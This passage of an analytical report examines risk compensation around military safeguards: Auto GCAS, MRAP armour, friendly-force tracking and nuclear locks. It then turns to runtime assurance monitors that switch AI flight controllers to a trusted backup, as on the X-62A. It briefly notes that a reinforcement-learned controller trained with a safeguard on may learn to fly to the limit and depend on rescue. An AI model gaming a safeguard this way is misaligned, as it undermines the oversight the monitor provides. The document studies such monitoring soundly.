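One of those rescued was a student pilot from an allied country who lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre over Arizona in May 2016. The computer rolled his F-16 upright and began a climb, and he regained consciousness in time to pull up harder. He later met the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base, in an auditorium named after Aaron George, one of its pilots. George and a photographer had died in 2001 when their F-16, which did not have the system, hit the ground. According to the Air Force Reserve Command,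 the squadron's commander said that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

The system has since spread to other aircraft. The US Air Force began fielding it on the F-35 in 2019, seven years ahead of schedule, and plans for it to protect more than 3,200 F-35s worldwide. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will start installing it on two more types. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version.

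### What the saves reveal about boldness

A save is a judgement that a particular aircraft would have crashed if the system had not intervened. It does not show that the pilot would have been in the same danger without the system on board. Suppose the system saves ten aircraft, but three of the pilots were in danger only because they flew lower than they would have dared to without it. The count of ten saves would be correct, but the system would have reduced the number of crashes by only seven.

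The rate of saves gives a rough check on whether pilots have changed how they fly. If they have not, the system should save aircraft about as often as F-16s used to hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that mid-air collisions destroyed about one F-16 a year and made up about 24% of losses, which implies roughly four losses a year. Ground collisions would then have destroyed about one F-16 a year if they made up 26% of losses, or two if they made up half. From September 2014 to July 2020 the system saved 10 aircraft, or 1.7 a year.

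These figures are consistent with either no change in how pilots flew or a moderate increase in risky flying, but not with a tenfold increase. Chance alone could produce ten saves at any true rate from 0.8 to 3.2 a year. The saves also came from only part of the F-16 fleet, so the old rate for the same aircraft must have been lower than one or two a year. On the other hand, some of the pilots counted as saved may have been about to pull up themselves.

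The counts include only two more saves after July 2020. If those counts are up to date, the pace has fallen, whereas one would expect it to rise if pilots were learning to rely on the system. However, the total is given as "at least", so it may be out of date.

Crash statistics would be even less informative than saves, because the system works so well. Lyons and colleagues say that its designers meant it to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in the historical record. If pilots respond by getting into $k$ times as many dangerous situations, the share of the old crashes that remains is $0.02k$, and the offset is

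$$\text{offset}=1-\frac{1-0.02k}{0.98}$$

If pilots get into trouble twice as often, they lose only 2% of the safety benefit. At ten times as often they lose 18%, and they would need to get into trouble fifty times as often to lose all of it. Peltzman's question, whether bolder behaviour wipes out the gain in safety, is therefore almost settled in advance for Auto GCAS. This assumes that the system copes with bolder flying as well as it would have coped with past accidents, which is uncertain. The system also relies on a terrain map, which can't help it avoid other aircraft. An enemy would certainly notice a force that flew twice as close to the ground, even if its crash record barely changed.

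### What pilots said

Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a 2012–2014 research project, led by the engineer Nhut Ho, on how people came to trust or distrust Auto GCAS. The researchers approached test pilots, engineers, managers and operational pilots. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho et al., 2014) covers the engineers and the history of the system, while Lyons et al. and Koltai et al. wrote about the test pilots.

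Fifteen test pilots, fourteen men and one woman, filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews. Koltai and colleagues also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals. All the pilots had flown with the system, and half had worked with it for at least two and a half years. The researchers looked for recurring themes in the pilots' accounts instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

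The biggest reason pilots trusted the system was that it did not act when it wasn't needed. They also valued its reliability in tests, its warning chevrons and an automatic pull-up that resembled the one they had learned in training. Many trusted the engineers who had built it, which made them more confident in it before they had flown with it.

Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who overtrust the system might "fly more aggressively or brazenly" and use it "as a combat tool". They single out the chevrons, which show pilots how much room they have left and so could help them use it up. They say the design assumes that pilots will fly just as they did before they had the system. They recommend research on the problem but report no pilot who had changed how they flew.

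The fifteen test pilots are also a poor guide to how pilots in an ordinary squadron would behave. They had helped to develop the system, people connected to the programme had put them in touch with the researchers, and their job is to test aircraft near their limits. Some told Koltai and colleagues that pilots from countries with a more conformist culture, or with strict control from the ground, might rely more on such automation. The study had no foreign participants, so this was a guess, and a donor could not use it to predict how a rival's pilots would behave.

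In *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, Richardson, Truong and Choi (2019) surveyed 142 active-duty F-16 pilots who fly with the system. They analysed the answers with a standard model of technology adoption, in which people use a tool more if they find it useful, and find it more useful if it is easy to use. The pilots' answers supported the first link strongly and the second only moderately.

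So pilots who thought Auto GCAS useful tended to use it. That rules out the possibility that the safeguard had no effect because nobody left it on, but it does not show whether pilots flew lower. A pilot who always leaves the system on and flies exactly as before is a heavy user with an offset of zero. Neither survey measured height, speed or the number of takeovers, and the evidence on Auto GCAS includes no direct comparison of flying before and after installation.

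### A rescue system or a wider envelope

Most of the accidents that Auto GCAS prevents do not appear to come from deliberate risk-taking. The Air Force Research Laboratory lists blackouts from high g, disorientation, distraction, overload and fixation on a target. An alert pilot gains little by waiting for the system to act, since the pilot does not control when it pulls up, and it does so with the wings level and in full view of anyone nearby. On this view, Auto GCAS is closer to an airbag than to better brakes, because it adds nothing to what an alert pilot can do.

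The problem with this argument is that a pilot can rely on the system without triggering it. Flying at 50 metres is more dangerous than flying at 150 partly because a pilot who looks away for two seconds may not have time to recover. If the computer protects the pilot during those two seconds, it reduces the danger more at 50 metres than at 150. As in the commander's model, this gives pilots a reason to fly lower, so the system can widen the operating envelope even if every rescue involves an unconscious or distracted pilot.

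Crews might also take more risk without flying lower. Because the system protects pilots who black out in hard turns, a squadron might turn harder. Because it also protects pilots who are overloaded or disoriented, which is more common at night and among new pilots, a commander might schedule more night flights or send students on difficult missions sooner. None of these changes would appear in a study that measured only minimum height. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says the next version of the system, which also prevents mid-air collisions, still allows "full-up, highly dynamic, close-in training" because it acts at the last possible instant. He is saying that hard training remains possible, but a commander could also take this as a reason to order more of it.

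Rules could prevent much of this. An air force might require squadrons to set minimum heights as if no aircraft had Auto GCAS, forbid pilots to plan a manoeuvre that depends on it, and investigate every takeover as a near-accident. Lyons and colleagues treat this kind of reliance as misuse, but squadron commanders don't have to follow a designer's assumption. The Air Force Research Laboratory and Lockheed Martin mention no rule on the subject in their public accounts of the system. A peacetime rule would also be easy to drop in a war, when the pressure to fly low is greatest.

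On balance, the known causes of the accidents suggest that Auto GCAS mainly rescues pilots who are in no state to save themselves. But they provide very little evidence about how commanders use the added safety, and the makers' combat marketing and the warning from Lyons and colleagues are both reasons to investigate that.

### The flight data that would decide it

The Air Force could probably settle the matter with recordings of its own flights. An analyst can use an aircraft's position, speed and attitude to calculate how many seconds the pilot had left, at each moment, to begin a recovery. The same calculation works for flights made before the system was installed. In the 10° dive from the earlier table, pulling up one second later means descending another 43 metres, which should be easy to see in the recordings. A squadron makes thousands of flights for every aircraft the system saves,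 so the analyst would not have to wait for rare events.

An analyst could also use the different installation dates. Air Force units with newer F-16s began to receive the system in 2014, while Lockheed Martin expected the Air National Guard's older Block 30 aircraft to receive it in 2020. As with the American seat-belt laws, the analyst could compare changes in the first group with changes in the second over the same years. Any constant difference between the Guard's pilots and the others would not affect the comparison. The analyst would still have to match flights by mission and terrain, because a squadron that moves to the mountains will fly closer to the ground with or without the system.

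If the system only rescues pilots in trouble, alert pilots should keep pulling up with as many seconds to spare as before, and nearly all takeovers should follow a period when the pilot did nothing or made the wrong movement. If it encourages pilots to take more risks, they should leave themselves less time after it is installed, and more takeovers should involve pilots who were flying normally but waited too long to pull up. Flights with the system switched off would be a useful check, because pilots who became bolder only because they relied on it should become cautious again.

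The analyst would also need the squadrons' orders, because a commander may have lowered the minimum height from 150 metres to 100 while the pilots kept the same margin above it.

A donor government could not get these recordings from a rival, but it could observe some of the same behaviour by using radar to track how low and how hard the rival's fighters fly in exercises near a border. It could collect several years of tracks before handing anything over. Sharing Auto GCAS would still bring the donor little benefit, because a fighter that hits a hillside in its own country rarely harms anyone else. The rival, meanwhile, would keep aircraft and pilots it would otherwise have lost. Based on the American record, it would save about 12 aircraft from a fleet of more than 600, even if its pilots flew no lower than before.

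## Case histories: armour, friendly-force tracking and nuclear locks

Research on Auto GCAS covers pilots but not the commanders who set their minimum flying heights. Mileage records, campaign histories and the locations of a country's warheads show more clearly how a whole organisation responds to a safeguard. None of this evidence is experimental, so something other than the safeguard may explain what the organisation did.

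### Armour in Iraq

During the war in Iraq, the US Army twice replaced its everyday wheeled vehicles. According to the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2010), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, it replaced light vehicles with medium ones between late 2005 and early 2008. In late 2007 it began replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones called mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), which were built to shield their crews from roadside bombs. It spent about $35 billion on MRAPs.

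Armour protects soldiers from the enemy, not from accidents, so it isn't a safeguard in the strict sense. But a unit with better armour faces the same choice as a squadron with Auto GCAS. It can do what it did before and lose fewer people, or go out more often and to more dangerous places.

Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, followed about a fifth of the Army's battalions in Iraq for 71 months and examined how deaths changed as new vehicles arrived. They controlled for province and month so that a vehicle would not seem effective just because it arrived in a quiet place at a quiet time. In their preferred analyses, they also compared each unit with itself at other times.

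For infantry, the economists estimated that replacing 100 light vehicles with medium ones prevented between 0.04 and 0.43 deaths a month, depending on what else they controlled for. Two of their three preferred estimates were about 0.36 and 0.43, and the third was 0.08. Over the three years they assumed a vehicle would last, the two higher estimates come to 13 and 15 lives saved per 100 vehicles. *The MRAP*, an article on the programme, quotes a similar estimate from them of one life saved for every seven medium vehicles. The cost was between $1 million and $2 million per life saved, well below their $7.5 million limit for good value.

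The heavy vehicles cost more than three times as much to buy as the medium ones but did not save noticeably more lives. In the same three versions, replacing 100 light vehicles with heavy ones prevented between 0.09 and 0.31 infantry deaths a month.

One possible reason, given by Rohlfs and Sullivan, is that the heavy vehicles arrived when the fighting was dying down and there were fewer lives to save. This is simpler than the other possibility, that better protected soldiers took more risks. The average medium vehicle belonged to a unit that suffered deaths or injuries on 0.44 days of the month, compared with 0.10 for the average heavy vehicle. As a rough correction, the economists multiplied the effect of the heavy vehicles by four, which lowered the cost of each additional life saved to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million. They call this evidence only "very suggestive". If the correction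 is about right, the heavy armour would have been good value in a more violent period, and greater risk-taking is not needed to explain why it saved so few lives.

### What the units did with their new vehicles

The Army also recorded its vehicles' mileage, so Rohlfs and Sullivan could check whether units used the new vehicles differently. The table gives their estimates of what changed when a unit replaced light vehicles. These come from the version of their analysis that compares each unit with itself over time and controls for province and month. The mileage figure covers all the unit's tactical wheeled vehicles and is given per vehicle replaced.

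| Type of unit | Deaths a month per 100 medium vehicles | Deaths a month per 100 heavy vehicles | Extra miles a month per medium vehicle | Extra miles a month per heavy vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry | −0.36 | −0.31 | −41 | −116 |
| Armoured and cavalry | +0.06 | +0.11 | +109 | −22 |
| Administrative and support | +0.06 | +0.05 | −10 | −190 |
| Other (artillery, engineers, military police, ordnance) | −0.19 | −0.27 | +344 | +602 |

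Only the two mileage figures in the last row are statistically significant, so the rest are weak evidence. Infantry units do not seem to have driven more. But mileage is a crude measure, because a platoon can drive the same distance on a more dangerous road.

The engineers, gunners and military police in the last row come closest to the pattern that would worry an opponent. The average tactical vehicle in the study drove 467 miles a month, so an extra 344 or 602 miles per vehicle is a large change. Deaths in these units also appear to have fallen, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. If both results are real, the armour made these units both safer and more active, like the invented air force that flew 12,000 sorties instead of 10,000.

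The added miles may have a simpler explanation. By late in the war, units used their remaining light vehicles only on base. Those vehicles drove very little, so almost any replacement would have driven more. The increase would still be an organisational response, since headquarters decided which vehicles could leave base, but it would not show that anyone had planned more missions. A unit may also have received better vehicles just as its work was becoming more demanding.

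Armoured and cavalry units responded differently. For each medium vehicle that replaced a light one, they drove about 62 fewer miles a month in tanks and other tracked vehicles, a statistically significant fall. The units seem to have left some of their heaviest vehicles behind once their trucks were better protected, and so may have given up more protection than they gained. Rohlfs and Sullivan think this may help explain why deaths in these units did not fall. Alternatively, the units may have changed vehicles because their work had shifted from fighting battles to patrolling towns, where tanks are less useful.

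Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), replying to a critic in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, describe this move away from tanks as strong evidence of a behavioural response to the heavy vehicles. Their 2011 mileage estimates fit that claim less well. The fall in tracked mileage with heavy vehicles shrinks to about 9 miles and is no longer statistically significant when each unit is compared with itself over time. The move away from tanks is much clearer for the medium vehicles.

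### Why counting attacks gives a different answer

The critic, Franz Gayl, wanted researchers to go through casualty reports attack by attack and compare what happened to soldiers in each type of vehicle. Rohlfs and Sullivan accept that a soldier whose vehicle hits a bomb is safer in an MRAP, but they object that this comparison assumes soldiers and insurgents behave the same way whatever the vehicle. Soldiers with safer vehicles may have taken more risks, and insurgents may have stopped bombing MRAPs and attacked soldiers on foot instead.

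The first suggestion is a conjecture, for which Rohlfs and Sullivan offer no direct evidence. The second is not risk compensation, because the additional deaths would result from the enemy's choices, but it complicates any attempt to measure an offset in war. Researchers could estimate the expected reduction in deaths by comparing individual attacks, and the actual reduction from a unit's total deaths. The difference would reflect both the soldiers' boldness and the insurgents' adaptation. Outsiders cannot calculate even this combined figure for Iraq, because security rules prevented Rohlfs and Sullivan from citing the studies of individual attacks.

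Officials used a cruder method. According to *The MRAP*, Rohlfs and Sullivan complained that the Pentagon counted every soldier in an attacked MRAP as a life saved, which would be correct only if all of them would have died in a medium vehicle. The count of Auto GCAS saves rests on a similar but more plausible judgement, since an aircraft seconds from the ground would usually have crashed.

Heavy armour also limited where and how troops could operate. Rohlfs and Sullivan heard of soldiers who avoided certain dirt roads and bridges because their MRAPs weighed too much. The vehicles were noisy and hard to manoeuvre, and crews struggled to deal with local people from inside them, but they could more easily use roads full of bombs. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) reports that the two economists thought the vehicles' bulk reduced the combat effectiveness of American forces. Gayl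 thought the study should have measured mission success as well as deaths. Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that this would take a lot of subjective data, so the armour's net effect on fighting power remains unknown.

All these estimates come from Army units in Iraq, so they cannot establish what happened in Afghanistan, where the roads, terrain and fighting were different.

### The Gulf War and the law of stretched systems

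Commanders can also respond to better equipment by asking more of the people who use it. The military analysts Cordesman and Wagner thought this had happened in the Gulf War of 1991, in a passage from their 1996 history of the war that Woods (2002) quotes in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*. They wrote that designers had meant much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify the operators' work, but almost none of it lightened their load, because leaders used each advance to make people "do more, do it faster and do it in more complex ways". The systems often required exceptional skill and endurance from their operators.

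Woods uses the passage to support his law of stretched systems, which holds that organisations use every improvement to get more done. He used it for the same purpose in a later book with Erik Hollnagel. He replaced the military terms in the quotation with general ones because he thought it could equally have described a hospital or an air traffic control centre, so readers can't tell from his version which equipment Cordesman and Wagner meant.

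Equipment that saves effort can also be a safeguard, since tired crews have more accidents. Suppose a new sight leaves a tank crew as tired after twelve hours as they used to be after eight. They should make fewer mistakes if the commander keeps them at eight hours, but if he orders twelve, they will be as tired as before and the only benefit will be a higher operational tempo.

Cordesman and Wagner were giving a considered judgement on a whole war. The passage contains no measurements comparing crews' working hours or fatigue with the new and old equipment. An army at war tends to work its people hard whatever they operate, so some of the strain would have been there anyway. The weakness of the opposition may also have helped raise the tempo. Rochlin and Demchak report that some critics thought the air combat looked more like a structured training exercise after the first few days. An attacker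 that meets little resistance can choose its own pace, and would probably have chosen a fast one with older equipment too.

The claim is too strong as a general law, because the infantry in Iraq do not appear to have driven more in better vehicles. It also does not specify how much of an improvement goes into tempo, so it cannot replace Evans's parameter $f$. It works better as a warning about a common mistake that Woods calls the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The usual baseline for an offset rests on the same assumption.

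Woods adds that operators invent ways of coping with the new demands, which hide the strain from the designers. When a failure finally occurs, reviewers blame human error. A donor who read a rival's accident reports could make the same mistake, blaming careless crews for accidents that began when a commander decided to use all the capacity a safeguard had freed.

### Tracking friendly units in 2003

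About a quarter of the Americans killed in action in the 1991 Gulf War were killed by friendly fire. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army fitted selected vehicles, mainly those of commanders, with Blue Force Tracking. The system determined each vehicle's position by satellite navigation and reported it over a satellite link, and a screen inside the vehicle showed the others as icons on a map. This kind of tracker gives a commander a picture of where the whole force is, while the identification aids that researchers tested on rifles are meant to help a soldier judge whether the person in their sights is on their own side.

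This could speed up an advance at night. A commander who does not know exactly where the neighbouring battalion is has to leave a wide gap, stop at agreed lines and ask for positions by radio. With the screen, he can narrow the gap and skip some of the stops. According to the Army's own accounts of the campaign, the trackers helped units find their way and stay together in darkness and sandstorms.

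Those accounts support the idea that tracking let commanders move faster at night, but they do not measure the effect. A commander's praise for a device does not show how fast his unit would have gone without it. Comparing vehicles with and without trackers would not help either, because they travelled in the same columns. American units also had night-vision equipment and ordinary satellite navigation, and their plan called for a rapid advance on Baghdad from the start. Some observers attribute the easy advance to Iraqi incompetence, although the Iraqis hid and protected their forces with considerable skill.

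Even if the trackers did raise the tempo of operations, commanders may not have accepted more risk. A battalion that knows where its neighbours are can move closer to them at night with no greater chance of shooting at them. Tracking therefore directly improves military performance, and a state could hardly give it to a rival purely as a safeguard.

Moving faster also makes the tracker less accurate. If a position report is five minutes old, a vehicle travelling at 10 kilometres an hour may be more than 800 metres from its icon, and one travelling at 40 may be more than 3 kilometres away. Commanders who move faster because they have the tracker therefore lose some of the protection that made the extra speed seem safe. Areas that look empty on the map may also contain friendly vehicles without trackers.

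An army could use exercises to measure how tracking affects tempo. The same units would make similar night advances with the screens on and with them off, and their commanders would choose the speed and spacing.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. It is meant to stop a thief, a terrorist or an officer acting without orders from using the weapon.

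Locks can affect how a state deploys its weapons, because they are only one way of preventing unauthorised use. Another is to store warheads and missiles separately, under different guards. Nobody can then launch a nuclear weapon until the two have been brought together, or "mated", which takes time and many people. The disadvantage is that an enemy might destroy the weapons before they are ready. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma, because leaders want their weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise.

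Locks make the dilemma less acute, which gives rise to an objection to sharing them. Feaver, both alone and with Emerson Niou, and the arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis have raised the possibility that safer weapons lead governments to adopt riskier postures. A government that stores its warheads separately from its missiles for fear of losing control of them might mate the two once it has locks. The invented figures below, which give the expected number of events in 100,000 years, illustrate how the locks could then do harm.

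| | Stored apart, no locks | Stored apart, with locks | Mated, with locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised use | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Launch ordered by mistake | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 15 | 5.5 | 55 |

In this example the locks prevent 95% of unauthorised uses in either posture, and even after the warheads are mated there are half as many as at the start, but the total from all causes still almost quadruples. A lock cannot stop a leader who has the code and believes a false report of an attack. Mating stored warheads takes hours, which gives someone time to discover the error, whereas mated missiles can launch within minutes. The objection is therefore strongest where a lock that protects against only one danger replaces separate storage that protects against several.

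The result depends entirely on the change of posture. If the state keeps its warheads in storage, the locks cut the total by almost two thirds. A state may also be calmer in a crisis if it knows its weapons would survive a first strike. Mating would then raise the number of mistaken launches by less than the table assumes.

The history of the American locks gives the objection some support. Around 1960, members of Congress found that American nuclear weapons in Europe were mounted on allied aircraft with very little American control. President Kennedy ordered locks for such weapons in 1962, and the weapons stayed in Europe. The locks made this existing deployment easier to defend politically. Without the locks, Congress might have pressed harder to bring the weapons home, although the wish to reassure the allies was a strong reason to keep them there anyway.

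### Four decisions about sharing

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines American decisions on whether to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. Ding finds that in all four cases American officials judged that the benefits of sharing outweighed the risks. But the help that followed was very uneven.

The Americans shared mainly the idea of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. In 1962 an official described the locks in a public speech, hoping that Soviet engineers would build their own. Russia received much more practical help in the 1990s, when the United States paid to secure weapons and nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

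The United States did not share nuclear locks with China. RAND attributes this to a lack of earlier engagement between the two countries' experts, which impeded cooperation even though circumstances tended to favour it. This seems to conflict with *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. He recalls that the two countries began cooperating on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and security soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. Both accounts can be true if civil cooperation did not create enough trust to discuss the inside of a weapon.

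After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan secure its nuclear sites but did not give it nuclear locks. RAND mentions a lack of engagement as one reason. It also says American policymakers feared that better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness, increasing the overall risk.

This is hard to reconcile with Ding's finding, because a net increase in risk means that the harm of sharing outweighs the benefit. The two accounts would agree if officials had worried about readiness but still thought that sharing would do more good than harm. In the donor's test, the right-hand side would then be larger than zero but smaller than the left. Most likely, officials disagreed with each other, or the same people weighed the matter differently at different times. Both accounts describe what Americans expected Pakistan to do, so neither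 is evidence of how Pakistan would have behaved with American locks.

### Whether any recipient raised its readiness

Russia received the most help, and its readiness fell. During the 1990s it sent far fewer missile submarines on patrol and retired many of its weapons. It had little money, and arms-control agreements and better relations with the United States had removed some of the reasons for keeping forces on alert. Most of the American help also went into fences, guards and the accounting of nuclear material, which do little to make a missile safer once its warhead is attached. There is little reason to expect such help to cause much risk compensation, so the Russian case is a weak test of the objection.

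Pakistan has said that it keeps its warheads and missiles apart in peacetime. In 2011 it tested a short-range battlefield missile, and its army might have to move warheads forward in advance to use such a weapon in time, which would be riskier. But Pakistan developed the missile to counter Indian plans for a rapid conventional attack, and it says it has built its own locks. If Pakistan does raise its nuclear readiness, American help with guards and fences is unlikely to be the cause.

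The Soviet case looks most like what the critics feared. At the start of the 1960s, the Soviet Union stored many of its warheads apart from their missiles. By the 1970s it had locks, and it kept much of its missile force ready to fire within minutes. Soviet leaders who feared losing control of their weapons may well have been more willing to keep warheads on missiles once the locks existed.

But Soviet missiles were also changing. The early ones needed hours of fuelling before launch, so there was little point in keeping warheads on them. Later ones could stand fuelled in underground silos for years. The Soviet Union also feared an American first strike, and the United States was keeping its own missiles on alert. Those reasons would probably have been enough for the Soviet Union to keep warheads on its missiles. Soviet engineers might also have invented locks without an American speech.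 To find out whether the locks made a difference, a historian would need Soviet planning papers that discussed them as a condition for mating warheads to missiles.

China is a useful comparison because it did not receive the locks. For decades it kept nearly all its warheads in storage, but in recent years it appears to have placed some on missiles and to be moving towards a force that could launch on warning of an attack. A rival can therefore raise its readiness without American help. If the United States had given China locks in the 1990s, critics would probably now blame the locks for the change.

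## AI safeguards and how military AI is used

Safeguards can change how people handle a weapon. A government may keep a nuclear warhead in a different place once it has a lock. Similarly, if adding a monitor to a fighter flown by a program leads to riskier flying, it is usually because the developers who decide when the program is ready, the commanders who give it tasks, or the operators who supervise it have responded to the monitor, not because the program feels safer.

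The people who build and use military AI can respond to a monitor separately. A developer may release a program after fewer tests because he expects the monitor to catch its mistakes. Without any change to the software, a commander may use it in busier airspace, or an operator who used to watch one uncrewed aircraft may be told to watch four, which gives each aircraft a quarter of the attention.

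Training is a partial exception. Developers train many flight controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour based on a score for each result. Some developers leave a safeguard switched on during training. If the safeguard prevents every crash and the program loses no points when it intervenes, training does not discourage flying right up to the limit, and the finished controller may depend on the safeguard to rescue it. From outside, this would look like risk compensation, although the program does not perceive risk. Developers can discourage this behaviour by deducting points for each intervention.

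### Runtime assurance step by step

Developers cannot easily prove by testing that a learned controller is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives commercial aviation's standard for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 3,000 years for a hundred aircraft flying day and night. A significant change to the software could mean starting the tests again.

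Runtime assurance avoids this problem by checking the controller's commands during the flight. It works in four steps, repeated many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft will be a moment later if it carries out that command.
3. A switching rule checks whether the aircraft could still stay within its limits from there.
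4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, a trusted backup controller supplies a different one.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) writes the rule as

$$u_{\text{act}}=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted state is in } C_S\\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the untrusted controller's command, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup's command, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command the aircraft carries out. $C_S$ is the safe set, which contains every state from which the aircraft can avoid breaking a limit. It excludes states in which the aircraft hasn't broken a limit yet but can no longer avoid doing so. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time.

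Suppose a drone must not cross a fence and can brake at $c$ metres per second squared. At speed $v$, it is in the safe set as long as its distance from the fence is at least

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2c}$$

If $c$ is 8 and the drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour, $d$ is about 48 metres. An organisation that distrusted the drone's software and had no monitor might limit it to 36 kilometres an hour everywhere, and the drone would then take 50 seconds to cover the last 500 metres to the fence. With the monitor, the drone could fly at 100 kilometres an hour until it was 48 metres away and then brake to a stop, covering the same 500 metres in about 20 seconds. The gain in tempo comes entirely from the organisation's decision to remove the speed limit.

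The backup can be much less capable than the controller it replaces. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the range of conditions the earlier design could handle.

Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the backup, which are usually simpler than the main controller, but they don't have to repeat that work whenever someone changes the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues say the method is popular partly because people want to update complex software quickly. They also warn that the method should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

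The warning matters because an air force may overestimate the monitor, as an airport authority might overestimate its collision alerts. If the air force clears an unreliable controller to fly because it believes the monitor prevents 99% of accidents, and the monitor prevents only 90%, the aircraft will crash ten times as often as expected.

The monitor also protects only against the dangers its designers programmed it to detect. A monitor programmed with the position of the ground and the strength of the wings will not stop a controller from attacking the wrong aircraft.

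### How the X-62A came to fly with AI in control

The best-documented military example is the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, used it for its Air Combat Evolution programme.

The programme began in simulators, where AI agents flying F-16s beat human pilots five times out of five. But according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), these agents had not yet been trained to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. AI agents first flew the real X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023 it spent two weeks in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents flew defensively at first and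 then attacked, including nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour.

One safeguard on the AI was a system of "safety trips" that dates from the 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The two pilots on board could also disconnect the AI themselves. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but said the tests were no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

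*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how restrictive such a test can be. It analyses a planned flight in which a neural network would bring the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with another aircraft. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a geofence, a virtual geographic boundary. The test aircraft would stay within a smaller flight envelope than a normal F-16 or Learjet, to leave the safety pilot room to recover. It would fly only by day, in good weather and between fixed altitudes, and the safety pilot would take over if other traffic came close.

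*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots did not have to intervene in the 2023 dogfights. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. These accounts do not give the number of automatic trips across the programme's 21 test flights, so they do not show how often the AI came close to a limit. Detecting a serious but uncommon fault would also take far more than 21 flights.

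The safeguards' effect on the pace of development is clearer. Kohler writes that the Air Force had prohibited machine learning in this role because of the high risk and the "lack of independent control". The trips and the safety pilots provided that control on the X-62A, and the team went from installing the first AI agents to flying them against a human pilot in less than a year. It changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and changed the flight software overnight for use the next morning.

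This is a fairly pure example of the designer's response. Nobody had become careless, and Gray's estimate suggests that the flights were as safe as ordinary ones, but the safeguards let engineers fly software they could not otherwise have flown. The official accounts do not compare the X-62A with a similar programme that lacked its safeguards, so they do not show how much time the safeguards saved. Still, the change from prohibition to practice dogfights is stronger evidence than anything available on Auto GCAS, where it is unknown whether anyone flew differently.

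Safety and performance did not always conflict. Shield AI, which supplied some of the software, recounts in *Autonomy for the World* that test pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. The company says that training with this rule immediately improved both precision and safety. This is a developer's account of its own product, but the rule could plausibly have improved performance directly, since an aircraft that rushes in too fast has little time to aim.

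It would be useful to know whether the agents fought better or worse under safety rules. The simulator agents that won all five of their fights did not have to follow those rules, and officials declined to say how often the X-62A beat the F-16.

### Flying at the edge of the limits

A safety trip suits a test flight, because little is lost if the test ends early. In combat, an aircraft whose safety trip suddenly disconnects its controller may lose the fight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* with a system called Guardrails. They argue that conservative safety trips may stop autonomous systems from achieving their goals, and they want an aircraft to be able to operate on the edge of its safety envelope.

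Instead of switching from one controller to the other, Guardrails mixes their commands:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{des}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{b}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$
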